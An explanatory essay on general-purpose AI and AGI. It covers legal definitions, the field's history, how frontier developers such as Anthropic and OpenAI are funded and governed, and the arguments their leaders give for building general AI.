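# Who builds general-purpose AI, who benefits, and whether its desirability has been examined

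## What general-purpose AI is and how generality became a goal

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can do many different tasks and was not built for any one of them. Familiar examples are the chatbots that people use to draft letters, fix computer code and ask about a rash. The opposite is narrow AI, which engineers build and test for one defined task or domain, such as reading postcodes or playing chess. A small number of companies now spend very large sums on making general-purpose AI more capable. Several of them also say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they expect to benefit everyone. Critics say the field adopted generality as its goal without first asking whether people want it, who wants it, and what they want it for.

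AGI is a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence would be more capable still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as a mind that thinks far better than people do in nearly every field they care about. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists nineteen conflicting definitions of AGI and related ideas, including Bostrom's.

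In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI on two scales that help to distinguish general-purpose AI, AGI and superintelligence. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is how many tasks it does to a given standard. A chess program performs far better than any human but has almost no generality. General-purpose AI needs only generality, while AGI also needs human-level performance, and superintelligence needs generality with performance beyond any person's. How much of each is enough for AGI remains an open question, and some writers were already calling existing chatbots AGI in 2023.

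### The legal term

*Article 3* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products, regardless of how its maker markets it. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping until they reach the market. The Act uses a separate term, general-purpose AI system, for a product that is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. In *General-purpose AI models*, the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says that a model trained only to spot faulty components on a production line, for example, falls outside the definition.

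"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so officials use a proxy. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. That much computation is typical for a model with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), a small model by current standards. The test does not bind the courts, and it has exceptions in both directions. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), on an explanatory website about the Act, lists models for transcription, image upscaling, weather forecasting and gaming that stay outside the category even above the threshold, provided they can do little else. At 10^25 operations, a hundred times the first threshold, the law presumes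 that a model is among the most capable and may pose risks to society at large. Its provider must then give the authorities safety evaluations and reports of serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers who do not comply.

This definition doesn't require a model to match or surpass people, so a model can meet it and still do every one of its tasks worse than a trained professional. Unlike AGI, which is a goal, the models that the law regulates already exist in large numbers.

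### A general method, a general model, a general agent

People apply the word "general" to quite different things, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another. A learning method is general if engineers can use it to teach machines many tasks, even if each machine learns only one. A model is general if that single model performs many tasks. An agent, meaning a system that acts on its own over a stretch of time, is general if it can take an open-ended goal and work out for itself which tasks the goal requires. (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues count eight senses of the word in machine-learning research, so even this sorting is coarse.)

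The owner of a small firm that imports tiles from Portugal can buy translation software. The method behind it is general, since its makers probably used the same type of neural network and much the same training procedure that other engineers use to transcribe speech. But the product only translates, so its makers know what it is for and can test it against translations they know to be good.

The owner can instead use a chatbot, a single model that will translate the supplier's invoice, explain the customs form and draft a complaint about the broken tiles. It is much harder to test, since nobody can list everything that users will ask of it. But she still decides what to ask and whether to send the complaint.

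Someone running a firm could hand it to an AI agent with the instruction to make it profitable. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the writer Michael Bhaskar proposed a similar test, in which an AI system has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. To pass, it would have to choose what to sell, deal with suppliers and spend real money without anyone laying out the steps. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) discusses the test among other attempts to define human-level AI.

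The owner may want only the translation software, or she may welcome the chatbot but object strongly to the agent. An agent that runs a whole business does seem to need a model as broad as the chatbot's, because a business produces tasks that nobody foresaw. But a model can answer questions on every subject without having access to a bank account, and a program can trade a single pair of currencies all night without a broad model. General learning methods, general models and general agents therefore each need a separate justification.

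### From Dartmouth to expert systems

The ambition to build general-purpose AI is as old as the field's name. In August 1955, four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a two-month summer study of what they called artificial intelligence. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The researchers wanted machines that would use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could then solve. They expected ten well-chosen men to make a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer.

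The budget was $13,500. Generality was the long-term goal, but the individual research plans that McCarthy and colleagues attached were much more modest than the conjecture. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, observed that any machine or animal can operate only in a limited class of environments, and proposed to begin with very simple ones. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM planned to write a program for one limited class of problems that require originality. The joint part of the proposal sets out seven technical problems and the reasons for thinking them soluble, but it doesn't name a use for the resulting machines.

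Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon made the first serious attempt at a general system in 1957, when they proposed the General Problem Solver. They wanted to represent every problem as a starting expression, a target expression and a set of rules for changing one expression into another. The program searched for a route from start to target by breaking the goal into subgoals. This suits proofs in logic very well. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1986) explained that the program went no further because most problems do not take that form, and most of what a person knows when solving them does not reduce to rules for rewriting expressions. McCarthy credited it with one lasting advance, which was that it was the first program to separate the machinery of goals and subgoals from the subject matter.

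Newell and Simon also devised production systems, in which one goal-seeking mechanism works through a set of if-then rules, and a programmer changes the subject by changing the rules. Although the method was general, the commercial products that came from it, called expert systems, were narrow. MYCIN, a medical program, had many rules for inferring from symptoms and laboratory results which bacterium was making a patient ill. But, as McCarthy pointed out, it could not represent the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body. Programs of this type could apply a rule about bacteria only to particular bacteria, one at a time, so they could not conclude that heating a sealed container kills all the bacteria in it. Accepting these limits allowed the programs to run reasonably fast.

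Companies took that bargain, and Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues describe the industry as going all in on a bubble. McCarthy chose generality as the subject of his Turing Award lecture in 1971 but found it too hard to write up. Fifteen years later, he reported that the problem was "almost as unsolved as ever". He thought the missing piece was a database of common sense, written in formal logic, that any program could consult. Other researchers thought machines might hold their knowledge as examples instead, and McCarthy wished them good fortune in making that proposal precise.

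### The phrase and the laboratories

The term AGI dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" in writing about nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud meant systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and could take over in almost any industrial or military operation that needs human intelligence, from managing a mine to planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble the brain, as long as they could replace people in this work.

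The phrase caught on in the next decade. The researcher Shane Legg, apparently without knowing of Gubrud, suggested it to Ben Goertzel as a name for the field's original ambition, at a time when most AI researchers worked on specialised problems. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin used it in the title of a 2007 book, and a series of conferences followed. Others argued for the same aim without the label. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. He assumed that human-level AI would mean automating most paid work, and argued that the way to get there was to build a single kind of system that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special-purpose machine for each.

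Legg, Suleyman and Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010. By 2022 the company said its long-term aim was to "solve intelligence" by developing more general and capable problem-solving systems, "known as artificial general intelligence". OpenAI began in San Francisco in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, but its commitment to AGI became formal later. When its charter appeared in April 2018, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) presented the aim as a change from the founders' looser purpose of finding out how AI could best serve humanity. About a week later, OpenAI's strategy director still described the goal more loosely in written testimony to the US House of Representatives, as ensuring that "powerful artificial intelligence" benefits everyone (Clark, 2018).

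In its charter, OpenAI describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work with economic value. In 2023, Suleyman and Bhaskar defined it instead as the point when an AI can "perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans". Because the first definition concerns paid work and the second cognitive skill, a system could meet one without the other. A machine that outreasoned every scientist alive but only answered questions might well meet the cognitive definition, but it would fail the charter's because it would not be autonomous. Systems that did most paid jobs better than people but could not tell a good joke would meet the charter's definition and fail the cognitive one. The charter's definition also leaves out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own parents.

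Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues observe that the definition in OpenAI's charter puts no explicit stress on generality. Taken literally, it would cover a large enough collection of separate specialist systems. OpenAI has also used other definitions. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which omits the charter's references to autonomy and economic value.

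### One model, many uses

Large language models then made generality something a company could sell. To train one, engineers have a neural network predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing and adjust its parameters after each error. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to choose a task in advance (the Act's term for this is self-supervision). Predicting text well draws on grammar, facts, translation, some reasoning and a working knowledge of computer code. A firm that would once have commissioned separate programs to translate and summarise could now use one model for both. This method was much closer to learning from examples, the route McCarthy had doubted, than to a logical database of common sense.

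OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Union's legislators were drafting the AI Act. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) recounts how ChatGPT's success surprised them. The legal category of the general-purpose model grew out of that episode.

OpenAI has kept generality as a goal even as its emphasis has shifted since its original charter. In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, its chief executive retained the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and added the goal of putting "truly general AI" into the hands of as many people as possible (Altman, 2026), although heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) presented the statement as less about AGI and more about power. Altman starts from the premise that the technology should be general and focuses on who will hold it and how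 to spread its benefits.

The critics want to discuss this starting point. Some object that AGI is too ill-defined to aim at, and a few, such as the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in 1976, doubted the idea of general intelligence long before the present companies existed. But a sharper definition would not settle whether AGI is worth building. For Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, every definition of AGI already contains an answer to the question of what is worth building, by whom and for what purposes. Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist at the AI company Hugging Face who had earlier worked on assistive technology, told Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, that the goal in assistive work is to help people, and that AGI plays no part in it. People who want a better hearing aid or an earlier diagnosis have a reason to want it,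 and the critics ask what reason there is to build a system that can do everything.

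## Who builds it, who pays and who controls the builders

About ten companies train the most capable general-purpose models. Five of these frontier developers are American or have American parent companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which absorbed his AI start-up xAI in early 2026. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

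Universities did much of the early work on AI but can rarely afford to train general-purpose models. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 attributed nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to companies, up from 60% a year earlier. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, working with the research group Epoch AI, compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers and estimated that companies' share of the total computing performance also rose, from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. About three quarters of the total was in the United States and 15% in China. These shares are approximate because the data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity. The largest machine in the data, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 chips and cost about $7 billion.

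The Dartmouth researchers of 1955 asked for $13,500. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft told investors to expect about $650 billion in combined capital spending that year, mostly on data centres and their chips. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI researchers can draw on their companies' advertising profits. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such source of funds, so they depend on customers and outside investors.

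Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in the whole of 2025 and $16.3 billion in just the first six months of 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for that half-year, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge. The shares Anthropic owed to investors who had lent it money rose in value with the company, and accountants record that rise as a loss. Without the charge, the business made an operating profit of about $1 billion in the second quarter. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter and grew by about 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion, according to figures relayed in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. OpenAI was earning at a rate of about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, nearly 20% below its own target, according to Wall Street Journal figures relayed in The Brussels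 Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble*.

### Investors that are also suppliers

Amazon put $4 billion into Anthropic in 2023, another $4 billion in 2024 and $5 billion in 2026, and has promised up to $20 billion more, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Google began with $2 billion in 2023 and has since added far more. Both companies invested through convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a price agreed in advance. That price was about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year. Anthropic's shares closed at $126 on December 4, 2026.

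Anthropic has in turn committed to spend $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business and $111 billion with Google's, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi. Both cloud companies resell Anthropic's models while also selling rival AI, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. When a bank pays to use Anthropic's model Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon can therefore gain as the reseller, as Anthropic's cloud provider and as its part-owner. Amazon also gains if the bank chooses one of Amazon's own models instead.

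Chip makers have made similar deals. Broadcom agreed in March 2026 to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, under a contract that forbids paying any of it out in cash. The loans only cover the rent that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom for equipment. They normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026). AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. In its October 2025 deal with OpenAI, by contrast, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy about a tenth of AMD for a cent a share. Anthropic also rents computing power from a direct competitor, SpaceX's AI division (Kahawatungu, *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, 2026).

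Investors call this circular financing and worry that part of the industry's growth is the same money going round. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes the worry but adds that Anthropic's growth has so far defied it. Amazon's figures suggest the worry is only partly right. Amazon has invested or promised a total of $33 billion, less than a third of what Anthropic must pay it, so customers or other investors have to supply the rest. If they don't, Anthropic will still owe the money, and Amazon could lose a large customer and much of the value of its Anthropic shares at the same time. Anthropic's commitments to all suppliers total roughly $900 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

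After Anthropic's stock market listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. At the December 4 share price, the two stakes were worth roughly $465 billion. Amazon's stake could rise to 23.8% if it converted all its notes, but it has chosen to keep an ownership cap that prevents this, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

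None of these shares carries a vote on general matters. Anthropic issues its strategic partners a separate class of stock, which regains its vote only when the partner sells it to an unrelated buyer. The partners have some contractual rights, for example over when Anthropic may draw on their money, and Google can make some of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Zinner points out that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. But a company that must find $70 billion in a year has a strong reason to keep its suppliers happy.

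### Anthropic's founders, its trust and its public shareholders

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026. It sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the previous record at $75 billion, which SpaceX had raised in June. The price opened at $111.50 and fell to $73.85 within a week. By December 4 it had recovered to $126, which valued the company at about $1.66 trillion, according to the German report *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). (News reports gave a value of $2 trillion on the first day, when the price was lower. The two figures must rest on different share counts, and the larger one presumably includes shares that Anthropic has yet to issue to noteholders and staff.)

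Anyone with a brokerage account can now own part of a frontier developer, but owning shares is different from controlling the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Two special shares determine who interprets that purpose, and neither entitles its holder to any of the profits.

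A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds the founder share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, however much new stock Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote on how to cast them. The ordinary shares, called Class A, carry the other 49.9%. Each founder also owns about 3.2% of the Class A stock, which carries 1.6% of all votes, according to Financial Express. If the seven vote together, they control about 61% of the total. A pension fund that bought a tenth of the Class A stock would spend over $90 billion at the early December price and get just under 5% of the votes.

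The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds the other special share and uses it to elect four of the seven directors, though one of those four seats carries an additional approval requirement. The founders control the general vote, which fills the other three seats. Public shareholders can attend the meeting and vote, but on their own they cannot elect a director, force a merger through, or block one the founders want. Anthropic does not expect to pay them a dividend in the foreseeable future. According to the prospectus, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

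If most of the founders cannot agree how to cast their share, however, it splits in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The Class A holders then decide the outcome, and people other than the founders own nearly four fifths of that stock. The founder share also expires once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Until then, outside investors' main recourse is to sell their shares. Delaware law also lets holders of 2% of the stock, or of $2 million worth in a listed company, sue directors who fail to weigh the public purpose properly. People who own no shares cannot bring such a suit, although the purpose concerns all of humanity.

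The trust's power is less clear. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but can choose directors who would dismiss him. Its trustees appoint their own successors. In late 2026 they were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with a fifth seat vacant. Thezvi considers this a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

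Critics have long doubted that the trust could resist determined owners. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes an original design in which a large enough supermajority of stockholders could act as a check on the trust, with a threshold that would rise over time. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The prospectus answers some of this by setting out the share classes, but it also moved power towards the founders. A deal lawyer writing for The Legal 500 compared seven drafts and found no founder share in the earliest, when the trust alone held control. Thezvi concludes that the founders can now overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees, who have a special class of share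 for certain votes, side with them.

Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, and Anthropic has put about 5% of the company into a fund for public benefit. The founder share lets them give away this wealth without losing control. Each founder's holding was worth about $30 billion in early December, so the remaining fifth would be worth about $6 billion. The structure protects the company from investors who want it to cut corners on safety, but it gives much less protection against mistakes that the founders agree on.

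Founder control is common among Anthropic's rivals. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Musk has similar control of SpaceX. None of these companies has an outside trust that elects most of its board.

### OpenAI: from charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, with donors and no shareholders. Musk gave $38 million in the first years. By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they wanted, so they created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could get back at most 100 times their money, and anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later.

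In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, a rich partner that had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board. The nonprofit had full legal control throughout, but it gave way because the staff could leave for Microsoft, and no charter could have prevented that. Anthropic's trust has not faced a public dispute of this kind, so its legal powers are also only a rough guide to what it could achieve in one.

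OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it planned to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and companies in those states, it decided to keep the nonprofit in control. The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. Later sales of new stock dilute these stakes.

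OpenAI removed the caps on its investors' profits, and whether its nonprofit gained or lost from this depends on how well the company does. If OpenAI becomes very successful but not extraordinarily so, investors might never have reached their caps and the nonprofit could have received little under the old rules, so it is now much better off. But if AGI brings the enormous wealth that OpenAI's founders had in mind when they designed the caps, most of it would have gone to the nonprofit under the old rules. The nonprofit would now receive about a quarter, plus whatever it gets from a warrant that entitles it to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

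The OpenAI Foundation has stronger formal powers than Anthropic's trust. It appoints all of OpenAI's directors and can remove any of them, while the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven. The foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model, and under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not profit, when deciding safety and security questions. The weakness is that when the new structure began, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee, whereas Anthropic's trustees and directors are different people.

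Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded xAI, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of taking his donations for a charity and enriching themselves by turning it into a business. He wanted the court to remove both men, undo the 2025 restructuring and award more than $100 billion in damages to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI replied that he was trying to hinder a competitor. The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. On May 18 a nine-person advisory jury found unanimously that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*.

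Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. He testified that he did not grasp the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023. OpenAI said he should have known much earlier, and the jury took less than two hours to side with the company. The verdict settled the case without deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. OpenAI's lawyer said the finding confirmed that the suit was a hypocritical attack on a competitor. Musk said there was no question that the two men had stolen a charity and that only the date was in dispute. The jury endorsed neither claim. Musk said he would appeal.

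### China's developers and the state's aims

China's frontier developers are also mostly private companies, and several of their leaders talk about AGI much as their American counterparts do. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek and funds it with profits from a hedge fund, has called AGI its goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Alibaba and ByteDance pay for their models with revenue from shopping and advertising, as Google and Meta do. Moonshot AI has raised money from Alibaba and other investors, and Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

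The Chinese government's published aims focus more on using AI throughout the economy than on building AGI. Its 2017 plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% of their potential uses by 2027 and 90% by 2030, in fields such as manufacturing, health care and local government. A factory could help meet those targets with a narrow system that spots faulty components. Some local governments explicitly support AGI, so the difference from the American companies is one of emphasis.

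The Chinese state can also influence these companies without owning much of them. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a seat on its board. City governments in Hangzhou and Zhuhai have invested in Zhipu. Since August 2023 any company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public has had to follow rules on political content, and many must first pass a security assessment. Regulators can instruct ByteDance's managers whatever its shareholders think, so a list of its shareholders is a much poorer guide to who controls it than the share classes in Anthropic's prospectus are to who controls Anthropic.

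### Who works at these companies

Few people do the work relative to the money involved. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and more than $6.6 million of annual revenue per employee. All seven of its founders came from OpenAI, and some had known one another for years before that. Companies have drawn researchers away from universities, according to Stanford's AI Index for 2024. In 2011, roughly 40% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry and a similar share went to academia. By 2022, about 70% went to industry and 20% to academia.

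These researchers come from many countries, but most work in the United States or China. The think tank MacroPolo used papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to identify the top fifth of researchers in the field. In 2022, 47% of this group had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. American institutions employed 42% of them and Chinese institutions 28%. Figures on other characteristics are patchier and older. In 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, reported that women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google.

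Employees often own shares too, and The Korea Times expected Anthropic's listing to make thousands of people millionaires on paper. Headcounts leave out the contractors who label data and rate the models' answers. Time magazine found in 2023 that an outsourcing company's workers in Kenya took home less than $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI.

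## The builders' case for general AI

The heads of the frontier developers have explained why they think general AI is worth building, mostly in essays on their own websites. They tend to combine several reasons, which support different kinds of generality. Five come up repeatedly. The first is that medicine, science and the economy are short of intelligence. The second is that general learning methods have a long record of beating specialised ones. The third is that one broad model can serve people for whom nobody would build a special product. The fourth is that somebody will build general AI in any case, so careful or democratic builders should get there first. The fifth is that delay means people die of diseases that AI might have cured.

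### Intelligence as the missing ingredient

In 2010, Demis Hassabis told venture capitalists that DeepMind's business plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He later recalled that people were quite confused (McDowell, 2026). The plan makes sense if the world's hardest problems all remain unsolved for lack of intelligence. Sam Altman stated that premise in his essay "The Gentle Singularity" (2025), where he wrote that intelligence and energy have long been the fundamental limits on human progress. With plenty of both, and good governance, he argued, people could in theory have anything else.

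Altman's argument in *The Intelligence Age* (2024) rests on the technical premise that humanity has discovered an algorithm that can learn the rules behind any kind of data, and that gets better at helping people with hard problems as it gets more computing power and data. The problems Altman had in mind include fixing the climate, establishing a space colony and discovering all of physics, as quoted in VentureBeat. The essay, which Barkett (2026) analyses as rhetoric in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, is only about a thousand words long and leaves out most of the steps between the algorithm and these achievements. In place of those steps, Altman writes, "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems" (quoted in Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia*, 2024).

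Hassabis is more specific about which problems suit AI. He gives three tests in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview with a Google colleague. The problem should have too many possible solutions to check one by one. There should be enough data, or a good enough simulator, for a system to learn what plausible solutions look like. And there should be a clear quantity to maximise or minimise.

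Predicting the shape of a protein passes all three. An average protein could fold in roughly 10^300 ways. Biologists had worked out about 150,000 structures over thirty or forty years. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from them to predict the structures of all 200 million proteins known to science. Hassabis calls this a "root node" problem because solving it opens up new branches of research. More than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used the free database, and over a third of them work in low- and middle-income countries, according to Fortune (2026).

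AlphaFold is excellent evidence that AI can speed up science, but it is a specialised system, and only the learning method behind it is general. Hassabis's three tests even favour specialised systems, since they pick out problems where somebody has already decided what counts as a good answer. He wants something broader because he thinks that asking the right question is the hardest part of science, and that the biggest advances of the next ten to twenty years will come from combining distant fields. A broad model might identify work in physics that already solves half of a biologist's problem, which a system trained only on proteins can't do, though a person could still decide what to do with the finding.

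### The compressed century

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) presents the most careful version of the argument. It avoids the term AGI, which Amodei finds imprecise, and instead defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The system can do whatever a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing laboratory work, and it can work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system is a general agent by definition, so the question is what the world would gain from having one.

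Amodei predicts that AI will bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He starts from the claim that a tiny number of major discoveries, perhaps one a year, arguably account for more than half of all progress in the field. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Other advances mostly follow from these discoveries.

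Amodei then argues that a shortage of talent limits these discoveries. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, for example, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects are often scrappy afterthoughts, so money alone doesn't explain their success.

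This evidence is suggestive but mixed. A researcher who has made one great discovery also gets better funding, better students and more freedom, which would help them make a second. Amodei mentions that other scientists held back early work on mRNA vaccines for years by failing to support it, so having the idea was not enough. A million artificial geniuses who need no grants might avoid that problem, but they might equally produce a million good ideas that nobody with a laboratory wants to test.

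Amodei next argues that many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers can pursue them in parallel. He guesses that if powerful AI supplies vastly more researchers, the rate of discovery could rise at least tenfold. Five to ten years at ten times the usual rate gives the 50 to 100 years of progress. This estimate depends heavily on the claim that everything else follows from the major discoveries. If those discoveries accounted for exactly half of progress and the other half kept its old pace, overall progress would be about five and a half times as fast, and a decade would contain 55 years of progress instead of 100.

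Amodei doesn't think intelligence can do everything, and he lists five things that limit it:

- The physical world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so that even enormous intelligence could predict them only slightly further ahead.
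- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- The laws of physics don't bend.

Some of these limits loosen with time, since a clever enough researcher can invent an experiment that needs no live animals or design a better particle accelerator. Still, the limits are why Amodei settles on a factor of ten. To fit a century of progress into a single year, scientists would have to get too many slow experiments right at the first attempt. He is more open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years than to a hundred years in one, because he sees the delay as fixed. Once the unavoidable years of waiting have passed, any number of projects could finish together.

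Discoveries also have to reach patients. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so detecting their benefit takes a huge study. A drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial. Regulators approved the COVID mRNA vaccines in nine months, and he thinks about a year per drug would be fast enough for the compressed century.

By June 2026 Amodei was putting more weight on the slowness of drug approval. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system, and warns that AI will jam that system unless governments reform it. At that pace, a drug that AI found in the third year of the compressed century would reach patients in the tenth or eleventh. The discoveries might still arrive on schedule, but whether the treatments did would depend on how effective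 the drugs were and on what legislators and regulators chose to do.

Amodei is the most careful defender of the view that intelligence is the bottleneck, and he holds it firmly for medicine, with some hope for poverty, and hardly at all for politics. If everything works, he expects reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer, and a human lifespan of about 150 years, though he says this list will almost certainly prove wrong in its details. He calls 20% annual growth in poor countries a "dream scenario", because economies involve so many human constraints, including corruption. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will help peace and democracy at all unless people fight for that outcome, since it is as useful to a dictator's police as to anyone else.

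This argument depends on an autonomous agent more than any other part of the builders' case does. Amodei insists that he is describing a "virtual biologist" that designs and runs experiments, not a tool for analysing data. If human scientists had to direct every step, their number would still limit the rate of discovery, and the tenfold increase would be hard to reach.

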